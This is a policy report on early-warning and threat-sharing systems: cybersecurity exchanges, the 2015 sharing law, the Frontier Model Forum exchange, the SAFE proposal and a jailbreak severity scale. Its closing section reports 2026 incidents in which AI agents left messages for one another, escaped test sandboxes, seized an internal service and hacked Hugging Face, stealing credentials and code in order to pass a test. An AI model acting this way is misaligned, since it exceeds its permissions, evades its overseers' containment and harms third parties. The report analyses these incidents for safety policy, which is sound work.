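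Private alerts may also be more valuable to AI developers than the WordPress results suggest. In 2016, warnings made the most difference when owners had no other way to learn of a flaw. Similarly, when a developer finds a weakness in its own internal tests, rivals are unlikely to hear about it unless that developer tells them. A 2015 American law sought to encourage companies to share cyber threat information by protecting them from some lawsuits. The notification trials can't show whether such protection works, because the researchers already had the information.

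Measuring the response would be harder. Security researchers could check a website from outside without the owner's help. An exchange could likewise test whether a way around a public model's safeguards still works, but to check a weakness in a company's private test environment, it would need the developer's records or an inspector with access.

An early-warning exchange among AI developers could not easily copy these trials, because there are too few developers. Suppose an exchange warned three of its six members at random, and only those three fixed the weakness. If the warning had no effect and three members were going to fix the weakness anyway, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of picking exactly those three. Even a perfect result would therefore be only moderately strong evidence that the warning worked. Most exchanges would also rightly refuse to withhold an urgent warning for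 an experiment.

For less urgent alerts, an exchange could borrow the staggered design of the Heartbleed trial. It could send each alert to three randomly chosen members on Monday and to the other three on Thursday, then compare how many in each group had acted by Thursday morning. One alert would show very little, but 30 would give 180 decisions to compare. Members might tell one another about an alert before Thursday, which would make the warnings look less effective than they were. A similar spillover occurred in 2016, when an administrator warned about one website repaired several others he ran.

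## Cybersecurity exchanges and legal protection for sharing

Outside such trials, most information about cyberattacks belongs to companies, which must decide whether to share it, often with competitors. The US government has encouraged them to share since the 1990s, first through industry exchanges and later through a law that protects those that do.

### How companies pool threat data

The Clinton administration called on industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where companies in the same industry exchange warnings about attacks. Nineteen technology companies announced one in January 2001. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes how this centre combines members' reports into a single picture of current weaknesses, threats and incidents and sends it to all of them. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems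 Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) notes that such bodies typically ask members to report attempted breaches, including failed ones, and to explain how they prevent breaches or limit the damage.

Members take a risk when they report. In January 2003, the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's reports of software flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors. Many companies were also reluctant, for legal reasons, to discuss their weaknesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*.

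The government added its own channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it for about $1 million a month. It is free for participants, which include federal agencies, state and local governments, companies, ISACs and foreign partners.

Participants send two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator describes a sign or method of attack, such as the internet address of a server that criminals use. A defensive measure is a way to detect or stop an attack, such as a rule that blocks that address. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) explains what happens next:

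- Software checks the submission for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer.
- CISA hides the sender's identity and adds a score that recipients can use to filter out weak indicators.
- The system sends the indicator straight to participants' computers. One collection goes to federal agencies, another to all participants, and a third to non-federal organisations that have signed a separate agreement.

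Unlike ASRS, whose analysts choose which reports merit an alert, AIS passes on everything it receives. This makes AIS fast but leaves most of the sorting to recipients. Participants told CISA they were troubled less by the number of indicators than by the difficulty of picking out those relevant to their industry. Some of their security devices also have little room to store indicators, so participants avoid uncategorised data.

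The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes how Treasury Department staff load useful indicators into monitoring software and search past records for signs of the same attack. The inspectors found that agencies generally shared information on time. They counted sharing as timely if the information was available in real time or as quickly as operationally possible, so a recipient could meet the standard without using the indicators it received.

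### Why companies may take more than they give

A company might prefer to receive warnings without sending any, even if sharing carried no legal risk. Gordon and colleagues modeled this with two firms that each spend money on security and can share some of the resulting knowledge with the other. The knowledge helps the recipient at no cost to the sender and can replace some of the recipient's own spending.

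Here is a simple version with invented figures. A breach costs a firm 100, and the probability of a breach is

1 / (1 + x + r)

where x is what the firm spends on security and r is the value of what it receives from its partner. A firm on its own does best by spending 9. Its chance of a breach is then 10%, so its total expected cost is 9 + 10 = 19.

Now suppose each firm passes on knowledge worth half of what it spends. Each can then spend 6 and receive knowledge worth 3, which gives the same 10% chance of a breach at a total cost of 16. Sharing replaces a third of each firm's spending, so both firms are better off but no more secure than before.

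But either firm can cut its costs further by not sharing what it knows. If firm A stops sharing, firm B has to go back to spending 9, and B's total cost rises to 19. B still gives A knowledge worth 4.5, so A needs to spend only 4.5, and A's total cost falls to 14.5. B has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both firms stop, each firm's total cost returns to 19.

Security stays the same in this example because a partner's knowledge replaces the firm's own spending one for one. In the full model, sharing always reduces spending, but security can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily the partner's knowledge replaces that spending. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms would need an extra incentive to keep sharing. They also assumed that neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. Such a gain would make sharing even less attractive.

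Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Firm i's sales are

qᵢ = aᵢ − b₁pᵢ + b₂pⱼ + Bᵢ

where aᵢ is its basic level of demand, pᵢ is its own price, pⱼ is its rival's price, and Bᵢ is the change in demand that results from both firms' investment and sharing. The number b₂ measures how readily customers switch between the two products.

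Sharing can increase firm i's sales in two ways. Customers trust the products more and so buy more, which raises Bᵢ. This trust also lets the rival charge a higher price, which sends some of its customers to firm i. If the rival's price rises by 10, firm i gains 10b₂ in sales. Because b₂ is larger when the products are closer substitutes, firm i then gains more from sharing, so fierce competition can be a reason to share. Larger firms also gain more from sharing.

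In this model, more sharing or investment by one firm encourages the other to do more of both. The model includes the cost of leaks, which rises as a firm reveals more about its own breaches and falls as its rival reveals more. Despite the mutual encouragement, Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms left to themselves would share less than is best for society.

The models give different results largely because they differ on whether customers reward security. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, better security only prevents losses, so a firm that gains a partner's knowledge has a reason to spend less. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind companies such as Symantec, which sold security products to large corporations that cared a great deal about how well the products worked. Some business customers of AI developers may care as much, but they rarely see what a developer sends to a closed exchange. A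 developer that shared generously might get little credit unless the exchange published who contributed.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists its main protections:

- **Antitrust:** companies can exchange threat information with competitors without breaking competition law by doing so.
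- **Lawsuits:** companies are not liable for monitoring their own systems for threats, or for disclosing personal information that relates to a threat.
- **Disclosure:** the public can't obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests.
- **Secrecy:** sharing information does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential.
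- **Government use:** federal agencies can use the information only for cybersecurity, apart from prosecuting certain offences that the Act lists.

Sharing is voluntary, and the protections apply only if the company shares a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure in the way the Act requires. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

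The Act protects the sharing of information, but customers can still sue over the breach itself or leave if it becomes public. The Act therefore lowers only the legal part of C, the cost of disclosure in the inequality at the start of this report. It also doesn't prevent free-riding, since a company with no legal worries can still take warnings and send none.

Lawfare points out that the Act's definitions saved companies from negotiating the meaning of each term in every sharing agreement, because they could refer to the statute. But the definitions also limit what the Act covers. A cybersecurity threat has to involve a possible unauthorised effort to harm an information system, so an AI agent that breaks into a server probably fits, but a model that only deceives its testers may not. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information,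 told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

### Did protection bring companies in?

The DHS inspector general's figures show that participation in AIS did not stay high while the Act was in force, which suggests that legal fear was not the main obstacle to sharing.

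| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
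| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS almost tripled in its first four years. The Act's protections may have contributed, but a useful free service might have grown anyway. AIS began only after the Act passed, so there is no earlier count to compare with. By 2024, participation had fallen 65% from its peak, although companies had the same legal protection throughout.

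Federal agencies have much less reason than companies to fear being sued for sharing, yet their participation fell just as sharply. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of participating agencies fell from 52 to 18 and the number of other participants fell from 252 to 87, a 65% drop in both cases. This suggests that something about the system itself drove participants away, such as the effort of using it or the low value of what they received. Agencies left even though a White House memorandum had told them to take part.

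The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. Poor information may also have contributed. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported on the inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, when participation peaked. The review found that the information wasn't always good enough to help participants identify and stop threats. In the 2025 review, participants said they found AIS useful, but only ten of the 135 the inspector general asked had responded, and those ten may well have been the most satisfied.

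The number of indicators is an even weaker measure of participation. In 2022 it fell by 92%, while the number of participants fell by only 10%. Nearly the whole drop in indicators came from the departure of one federal partner that had shared about 9 million of them. FedScoop reported that the partner had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS.

In 2024 the number of indicators rose almost tenfold, again because of one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, or about 4.4 million indicators in each. The total probably includes most of them twice. Without this platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, less than 40% above the year before.

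Free-riding could explain why all the contributors other than the platform together supplied only 11% of the public collection, but there are other possible explanations. Some federal agencies said they had nothing to offer that others didn't already know. The platform also passes on data from its customers, so its contribution may represent many companies that don't appear in the count.

The Act also protects sharing outside AIS, whether through ISACs or directly between companies, and some companies may have left AIS for a service they preferred. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises industry, argues that organisations have shared more over the past decade and often relied on the Act to do so. That may be true, but the firm's account is weaker evidence than a count of what was shared.

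### The lapse of 2025

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November restored the protections until 30 January 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that they then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February, a new law renewed the Act until 30 September 2026 and backdated the protections to cover the gaps. Congress later extended the Act to 11 December.

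On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that the Act was still due to expire in December. The House had passed a defence bill that would renew it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, had blocked any long renewal that did not also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 3 December, the Senate's majority leader took the first procedural step towards a funding bill that might include the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Negotiators had not yet released the text, so with about a week left it was unclear whether the Act would be renewed in time.

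Researchers could have used the first lapse to see how companies act without legal protection, but nobody seems to have published a count of sharing before and during it. The inspector general's figures end in 2024, so the evidence on the lapse's effect is limited to predictions and impressions.

The most alarming prediction, from analysts and political staffers, was that sharing could fall by 80%, according to Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025). They were guessing before anyone could have seen the effects, and many people in the debate wanted Congress to renew the Act.

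Later accounts were much less alarming. About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). His statement is more credible because he wanted a ten-year renewal and so had a reason to describe the lapse as harmful. However, he also credited the steady sharing to his agency's good reputation, so he wasn't neutral. A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" either.

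Sharing therefore probably didn't fall by 80%, although a smaller fall might have gone unnoticed. Delays would also have been hard to see. Ari Schwartz, who leads the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that before 2015, legal reviews often took so long that information was out of date when it reached the government. According to Inside Cybersecurity, he thought lawyers were slowly returning to the process during the lapse. If he was right, companies could have sent as many warnings as before, but too late to be useful.

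The six weeks without protection are also a poor guide to what would happen if the Act expired permanently. Companies had reason to expect a renewal, and senators had already proposed to backdate it. Many companies had agreements and software in place that kept working. Any fall in sharing would also have been hard to interpret, because the government shutdown covered the same weeks.

New exchanges may suffer more from this uncertainty than established ones. Daniel thought it may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. In July 2026, industry associations warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse meant to help companies and agencies find and fix software flaws quickly. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quoted their letter, which claimed that the administration considered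 the programme dependent on the Act. The associations were lobbying for renewal, so they may have overstated the danger. But a new exchange has to persuade each company's lawyers before it receives its first report, and that is harder when the legal protection may expire within weeks.

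## The Frontier Model Forum exchange and the proposed alternatives

AI developers set up their own exchange in March 2025 under an agreement among themselves rather than a dedicated law. All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

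### What members share and how they may use it

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or training data that an attacker has tampered with,
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind an attack and what methods they use, and
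- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

A new jailbreak clearly belongs on this list. An agent's escape from a security test fits less clearly, because the weakness may be in the test environment rather than the model. The escape might still count as a capability of concern, since those include autonomy. Sharing is voluntary, but a member that wants to warn the others needs to know that the agreement covers what it tells them.

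The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. Recipients may improve their safeguards, threat detection, monitoring, incident response plans and internal safety policies. They may also design evaluations, look for the same weakness in their own systems, do safety research, and train models to close known safety gaps.

These limits matter because a warning can be commercially valuable. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn how far ahead that developer is. The limits are also hard to enforce, since an engineer who reads such a report can't forget it when planning the next product.

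The list of uses only covers what a recipient is allowed to do with a warning. None of the Forum's public accounts of the agreement mentions a duty to act, a deadline or any follow-up. As far as they show, a member could learn of a jailbreak that works on its own model and leave the model unchanged.

Everyone else is outside the exchange, including Elon Musk's xAI, all Chinese developers, independent researchers, governments and the businesses that build on members' models. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. The gap could be harmful because flaws often carry over from one AI system to another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* estimates that a researcher who finds a flaw may need to tell a dozen or more organisations.

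How much the gap matters depends on the danger. Suppose twelve developers have the same weakness and the exchange reaches six of them, all of which fix it. If the danger is agents escaping during tests, the exchange has roughly halved it. If the danger is a criminal looking for a model that will write malicious software, the exchange may have achieved much less, because the criminal can use a model from one of the other six.

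### What the Forum has published about results

The Frontier Model Forum's claims about its results have become stronger. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. Three months later, it said in the brief that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. That causal claim needs more evidence than the earlier one.

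The Forum's web page on the exchange, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three public updates. None of them gives

- the number of reports or alerts,
- how many of the six members contributed,
- how long recipients took to act, or
- a named case in which one member's warning led another to change something.

The closest thing to a named case dates from before the agreement. The Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. This was an early warning only if the researchers heard before publication, since afterwards they could have read the same material themselves. The Forum doesn't say when they heard or what they did next.

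Members have also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. This work is useful, but it doesn't show how members respond to an urgent warning.

Confidentiality explains some of the silence, because describing a jailbreak that worked could help attackers, but it doesn't explain the lack of totals. ASRS, the aviation system, also promises confidentiality, and Connell was still able to publish how recipients replied to 2,212 alerts. If the Forum had sent each of 40 alerts to five companies, it could report how many of the 200 outcomes were "fixed," "not affected," "still working on it" or "no reply," along with the median time to a first precaution, without identifying a company or a flaw.

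The exchange may well be working, but the only public evidence comes from the organisation that runs it, which has an interest in showing that voluntary sharing succeeds.

In 2026, members reportedly also shared information about attempts to copy their models. An outsider can do this by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is about the easiest case for an exchange, because the company that reports is the victim and has little to be embarrassed about, and all the members lose money if copying becomes common. In terms of the inequality at the start of this report, reporting has a large benefit and little downside. A member whose own agents had broken into somebody's servers would have much more to lose by reporting it.

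### Why antitrust law matters

Antitrust law probably affects what developers do about a warning more than whether they send one. American law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to break this law, because the rival still decides for itself what to do. If six companies agree to hold back their next models, the legal risk is much greater, because that looks like an agreement to limit supply. Even separate decisions can look suspicious if rivals talk privately and then all delay a product in the same week.

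This is a problem because some precautions are attractive only if everyone takes them. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 5 units of work and would prevent a loss of 50. Under the cost-loss rule, the developer should act if the chance of harm is above 10%. But if it would also lose 10 units of business to rivals that don't take the precaution, its total cost is 15 and the threshold rises to 30%. A developer that believed a warning had a 20% chance of being right would act only if its rivals did too.

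In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's news, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objected. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

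His concern about joint delays is reasonable, since the leading companies could use a safety pause to protect their lead. It also applies to some extent to a closed exchange, because a newcomer that never receives the warnings may end up with a less safe product. The Forum could deal with this by admitting any developer that can keep a secret. Joint delays are harder to deal with, because outsiders may not be able to tell a pause that makes everyone safer from one that suits the market leaders.

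A Republican congressman from Ohio had already drafted an exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) that would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks without notifying anyone, provided they did so in good faith and only to deal with those risks. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, but they would first have to give the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the planned restrictions. The text sets no waiting period, so companies could apparently send the notice and stop a dangerous type of test on the same day.

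It covers risks including weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states, and AI that evades human control. This last risk includes deceptive behaviour by a model, which the 2015 cybersecurity law may not cover.

Still, the amendment would leave a cautious lawyer with plenty to worry about:

- A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove its good faith and its exclusive purpose.
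- Companies that received information would need internal controls to stop staff from using it for other purposes.
- The exemption would not apply if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

The last condition gives a lot of power to an agency whose chairman already distrusts such requests. The exemption would also be limited to antitrust law, so a company that shared details of an incident could still be sued by people the incident harmed.

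Latta's text, dated 18 June 2026 and marked as a discussion draft, was a proposal for the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may vote on. It had evidently not become law by September, when Amodei was still asking for a waiver. The Forum's exchange therefore operates without an antitrust exemption. The Forum says it designed the exchange to comply with antitrust law, which suggests that the law has not prevented members from sharing warnings, though it may have made them more careful about what they say.

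### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Recipients of many warnings also have to decide which to deal with first. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| What the score measures | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
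| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical, but the score for capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go.

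Two invented jailbreaks show why that limit is useful. The first is a well-known trick that gets a model to flood one website with traffic, which criminals can already pay others to do. It scores 0 for gain and scope and 3 for each kind of ease. The second gives an attacker nearly everything the model can do, but finding and using it takes an expert and a large budget. It scores 3 for gain and scope and 0 for each kind of ease. Both add up to 6, yet the second is far more worrying for a developer whose model has unusual abilities. Because capability gain limits the final rating, the second should be rated higher.

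Participants in CISA's automated system found it hard to sort warnings, and a shared rating scale could help. Members of the exchange could also agree in advance what each rating requires. For example, a critical rating might mean that every recipient tests its own models within a day. Like the rainfall triggers that aid agencies use, the rating would then set off an agreed response, and an engineer would not have to argue for time to run the tests.

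The scale is less useful for deciding how much to spend on a fix. The cost-loss rule multiplies the chance of harm by its size, while the scale adds scores. Adding gives the same ranking as multiplying only if each extra point represents the same proportional increase in harm or likelihood, such as a tenfold increase. Scores based on verbal descriptions are unlikely to be that exact.

Ratings also go out of date. A jailbreak scores for capability gain only if it lets attackers do more than they already could, so the same jailbreak may score lower in 2028 than in 2026. That is sensible for setting priorities, but a fall in the number of critical ratings would not prove that safeguards had improved. A rating based on the sender's model may also be wrong for the recipient's. A jailbreak that does little with a weak model could be dangerous with a stronger one, so a recipient should test the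 jailbreak on its own model before dismissing the warning.

A company that rates a flaw in its own model may be tempted to score it low, especially if the rating could later become public. An independent scorer would reduce that risk.

The scale is a draft open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The scale closely resembles one that Anthropic proposed in July. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled its version on the standard severity scores for software flaws and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others. All four companies belong to the Forum, so they seem likely to use the final scale.

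### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second group of companies has proposed an exchange with many more members and stricter rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from security tests and broken into other companies' systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. Hugging Face was one of the companies the agents had hacked.

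According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report an AI system that

- gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report some near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent had seemed to be attacking only a simulation, though they could offer that as an explanation. They would keep records of the agent's instructions, actions and access rights so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

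The draft would require a member to tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers should hear within 72 hours if there is credible evidence that their data was exposed. The member would then have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to give an update on repairs. This schedule resembles the phased duty Wei and Heim suggested.

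All of these deadlines apply to the organisation that had the incident. Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions a deadline for SAFE to warn other developers, or a duty for those developers to act. The fastest warnings would go to the victims, who need them, but a rival with the same weakness might have to wait for SAFE's recommendations. Those would deal with recurring failures, so the rival could learn of a danger only after several other companies had suffered from it. ASRS can issue an alert based on one credible report, and SAFE would be more useful as an early-warning system if it did the same.

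The recommendations could be easy to act on once they arrived. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the project, says in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) that SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. A company could run a test to find out whether it had the weakness, and run it again after the repair. Such tests would improve on the clear instructions that helped in the notification trials.

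Reports of near misses may be the most valuable part of the scheme. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Other developers can learn about it only if someone tells them. Warnings to website owners also made the most difference when the owners had no other way of learning about the problem.

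SAFE would give reporters much less protection than ASRS, the system its supporters compare it with. It has no formal safe harbour, and it would ask many members to publish an account of their own failure within a month. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software controlling an agent could serve as its flight recorder. But flight recorders are used in accident investigation, which aviation keeps separate from ASRS. SAFE would combine investigation with reporting, so companies would hand over detailed evidence against themselves without the protection that persuaded pilots to report.

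Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. He said this within days of the launch, before anyone had been asked to report a real incident, and he was speaking for one of the companies behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were involved in the incidents that prompted the proposal, were not members of the alliance.

Another question is who should hold the reports. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who once reported his own mistake to ASRS, argued in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that pilots trust ASRS because a public body with no commercial interest runs it. In SAFE, by contrast, governments would only be observers. Accascina wanted individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, so that a company could not block publication just to avoid embarrassment.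 In reply, a reader doubted that lawmakers would give AI companies the immunity that pilots get. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without waiting for a report, while an AI exchange would depend on companies to volunteer the evidence.

In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments, so there is no record of how members respond to its warnings.

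### Warning people outside the industry

Sometimes the people who most need a warning are outside the AI companies. If a company finds that its new model can break into the control systems of water plants, the plants' operators need time to prepare. Under a 2024 proposal called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, whoever discovers a capability that could be used for both defence and attack would report it to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or as a legal duty. The coordinator would pass important reports to government agencies and others who could prepare defences.

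As with a famine forecast, the warning could arrive before any harm occurs, but a water company might still lack the money or staff to act on it.

| Design | Who gets the warning | Who must report | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange | The other member companies | Nobody | Nobody |
| SAFE (draft) | Affected organisations first, then others through recommendations | Members, under the exchange's rules | No stated duty for other developers |
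| Coordinated disclosure (proposal) | Government agencies and others who can prepare defences | Depends on whether the scheme is voluntary | Depends on the recipient's existing duties |

People outside the companies also find flaws, and none of the Forum's public accounts describes a way for them to send a warning through its exchange. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a central organisation to sort reports and coordinate the response. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen companies separately. A single form sent to all of them would remove much of that work, but each company would still have to decide what to do.

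The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a different kind of central body: an AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would spread warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. One advantage is that many of the recipients already belong to an ISAC for their own industry. As in any ISAC, though, members could receive warnings without sending any.

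In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research which work on AI security mattered most. The specialists ranked information and incident sharing second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked playbooks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness.

OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating something much simpler. Fladgate reports that each would let the other probe its commercial models for weaknesses, under a legally binding agreement that neither would keep the other's data. A company that found a weakness would know whom to tell, and could later repeat the attack to check whether the other had fixed it. Because the tests would cover only commercial models, they would not reveal a weakness in the private environments where each company tests its next model.

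## The 2026 agent incidents and whether one developer's warning moved the others

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from security tests and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all eventually admitted such cases. All four belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had hired the same outside testing company, Irregular, so a warning from any one of them could have helped the other three.

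### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI's technical report on the first known case describes several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet from an environment that should have kept them off it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking skills but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed an internal software service, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

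Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them pass the test. They took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code.

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks' warning from inside the company. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board or its significance when they dealt with the crash in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. As with the Babcock & Wilcox memo before Three Mile Island, the people who understood the danger worked for the same company as those who could have dealt with it.

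A pooled channel would probably have received nothing at this stage. Staff who didn't think the June alert justified stopping a test were unlikely to think it worth reporting to competitors. OpenAI did send one outside warning, on 6 July, to the maker of the software that the agents had taken over. That warning was about a flaw in the software, and software companies have long-established ways to receive such reports. But OpenAI doesn't mention telling other developers that agents were trying to get out of their tests.

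Most of what we know about these weeks comes from OpenAI. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the signs in May and June, the crash on 4 July, and the response after the attack. Three of the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to their statement reproduced in Pacifici's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked it.

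### The notice that OpenAI read as a customer

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and said it suspected an AI agent. The company didn't yet know whose agent it was or whether customers had lost data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a much fuller account on 27 July and later corrected some details, including how long the attack had lasted. These successive disclosures resemble the phased reporting that Wei and Heim recommend.

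OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It discovered its connection to the attack separately, after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

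The public notice seems to have contributed little to this discovery, since OpenAI would presumably have asked about the passwords anyway. Hugging Face had described the attack from the victim's side, so readers naturally asked whether they were victims too. OpenAI had more reason than most to ask whether it was the attacker, because 11 days earlier it had found its agents in control of one of its services. An alert for every developer to check whether its test agents had reached the internet might have worked faster, but Hugging Face didn't know enough to write one.

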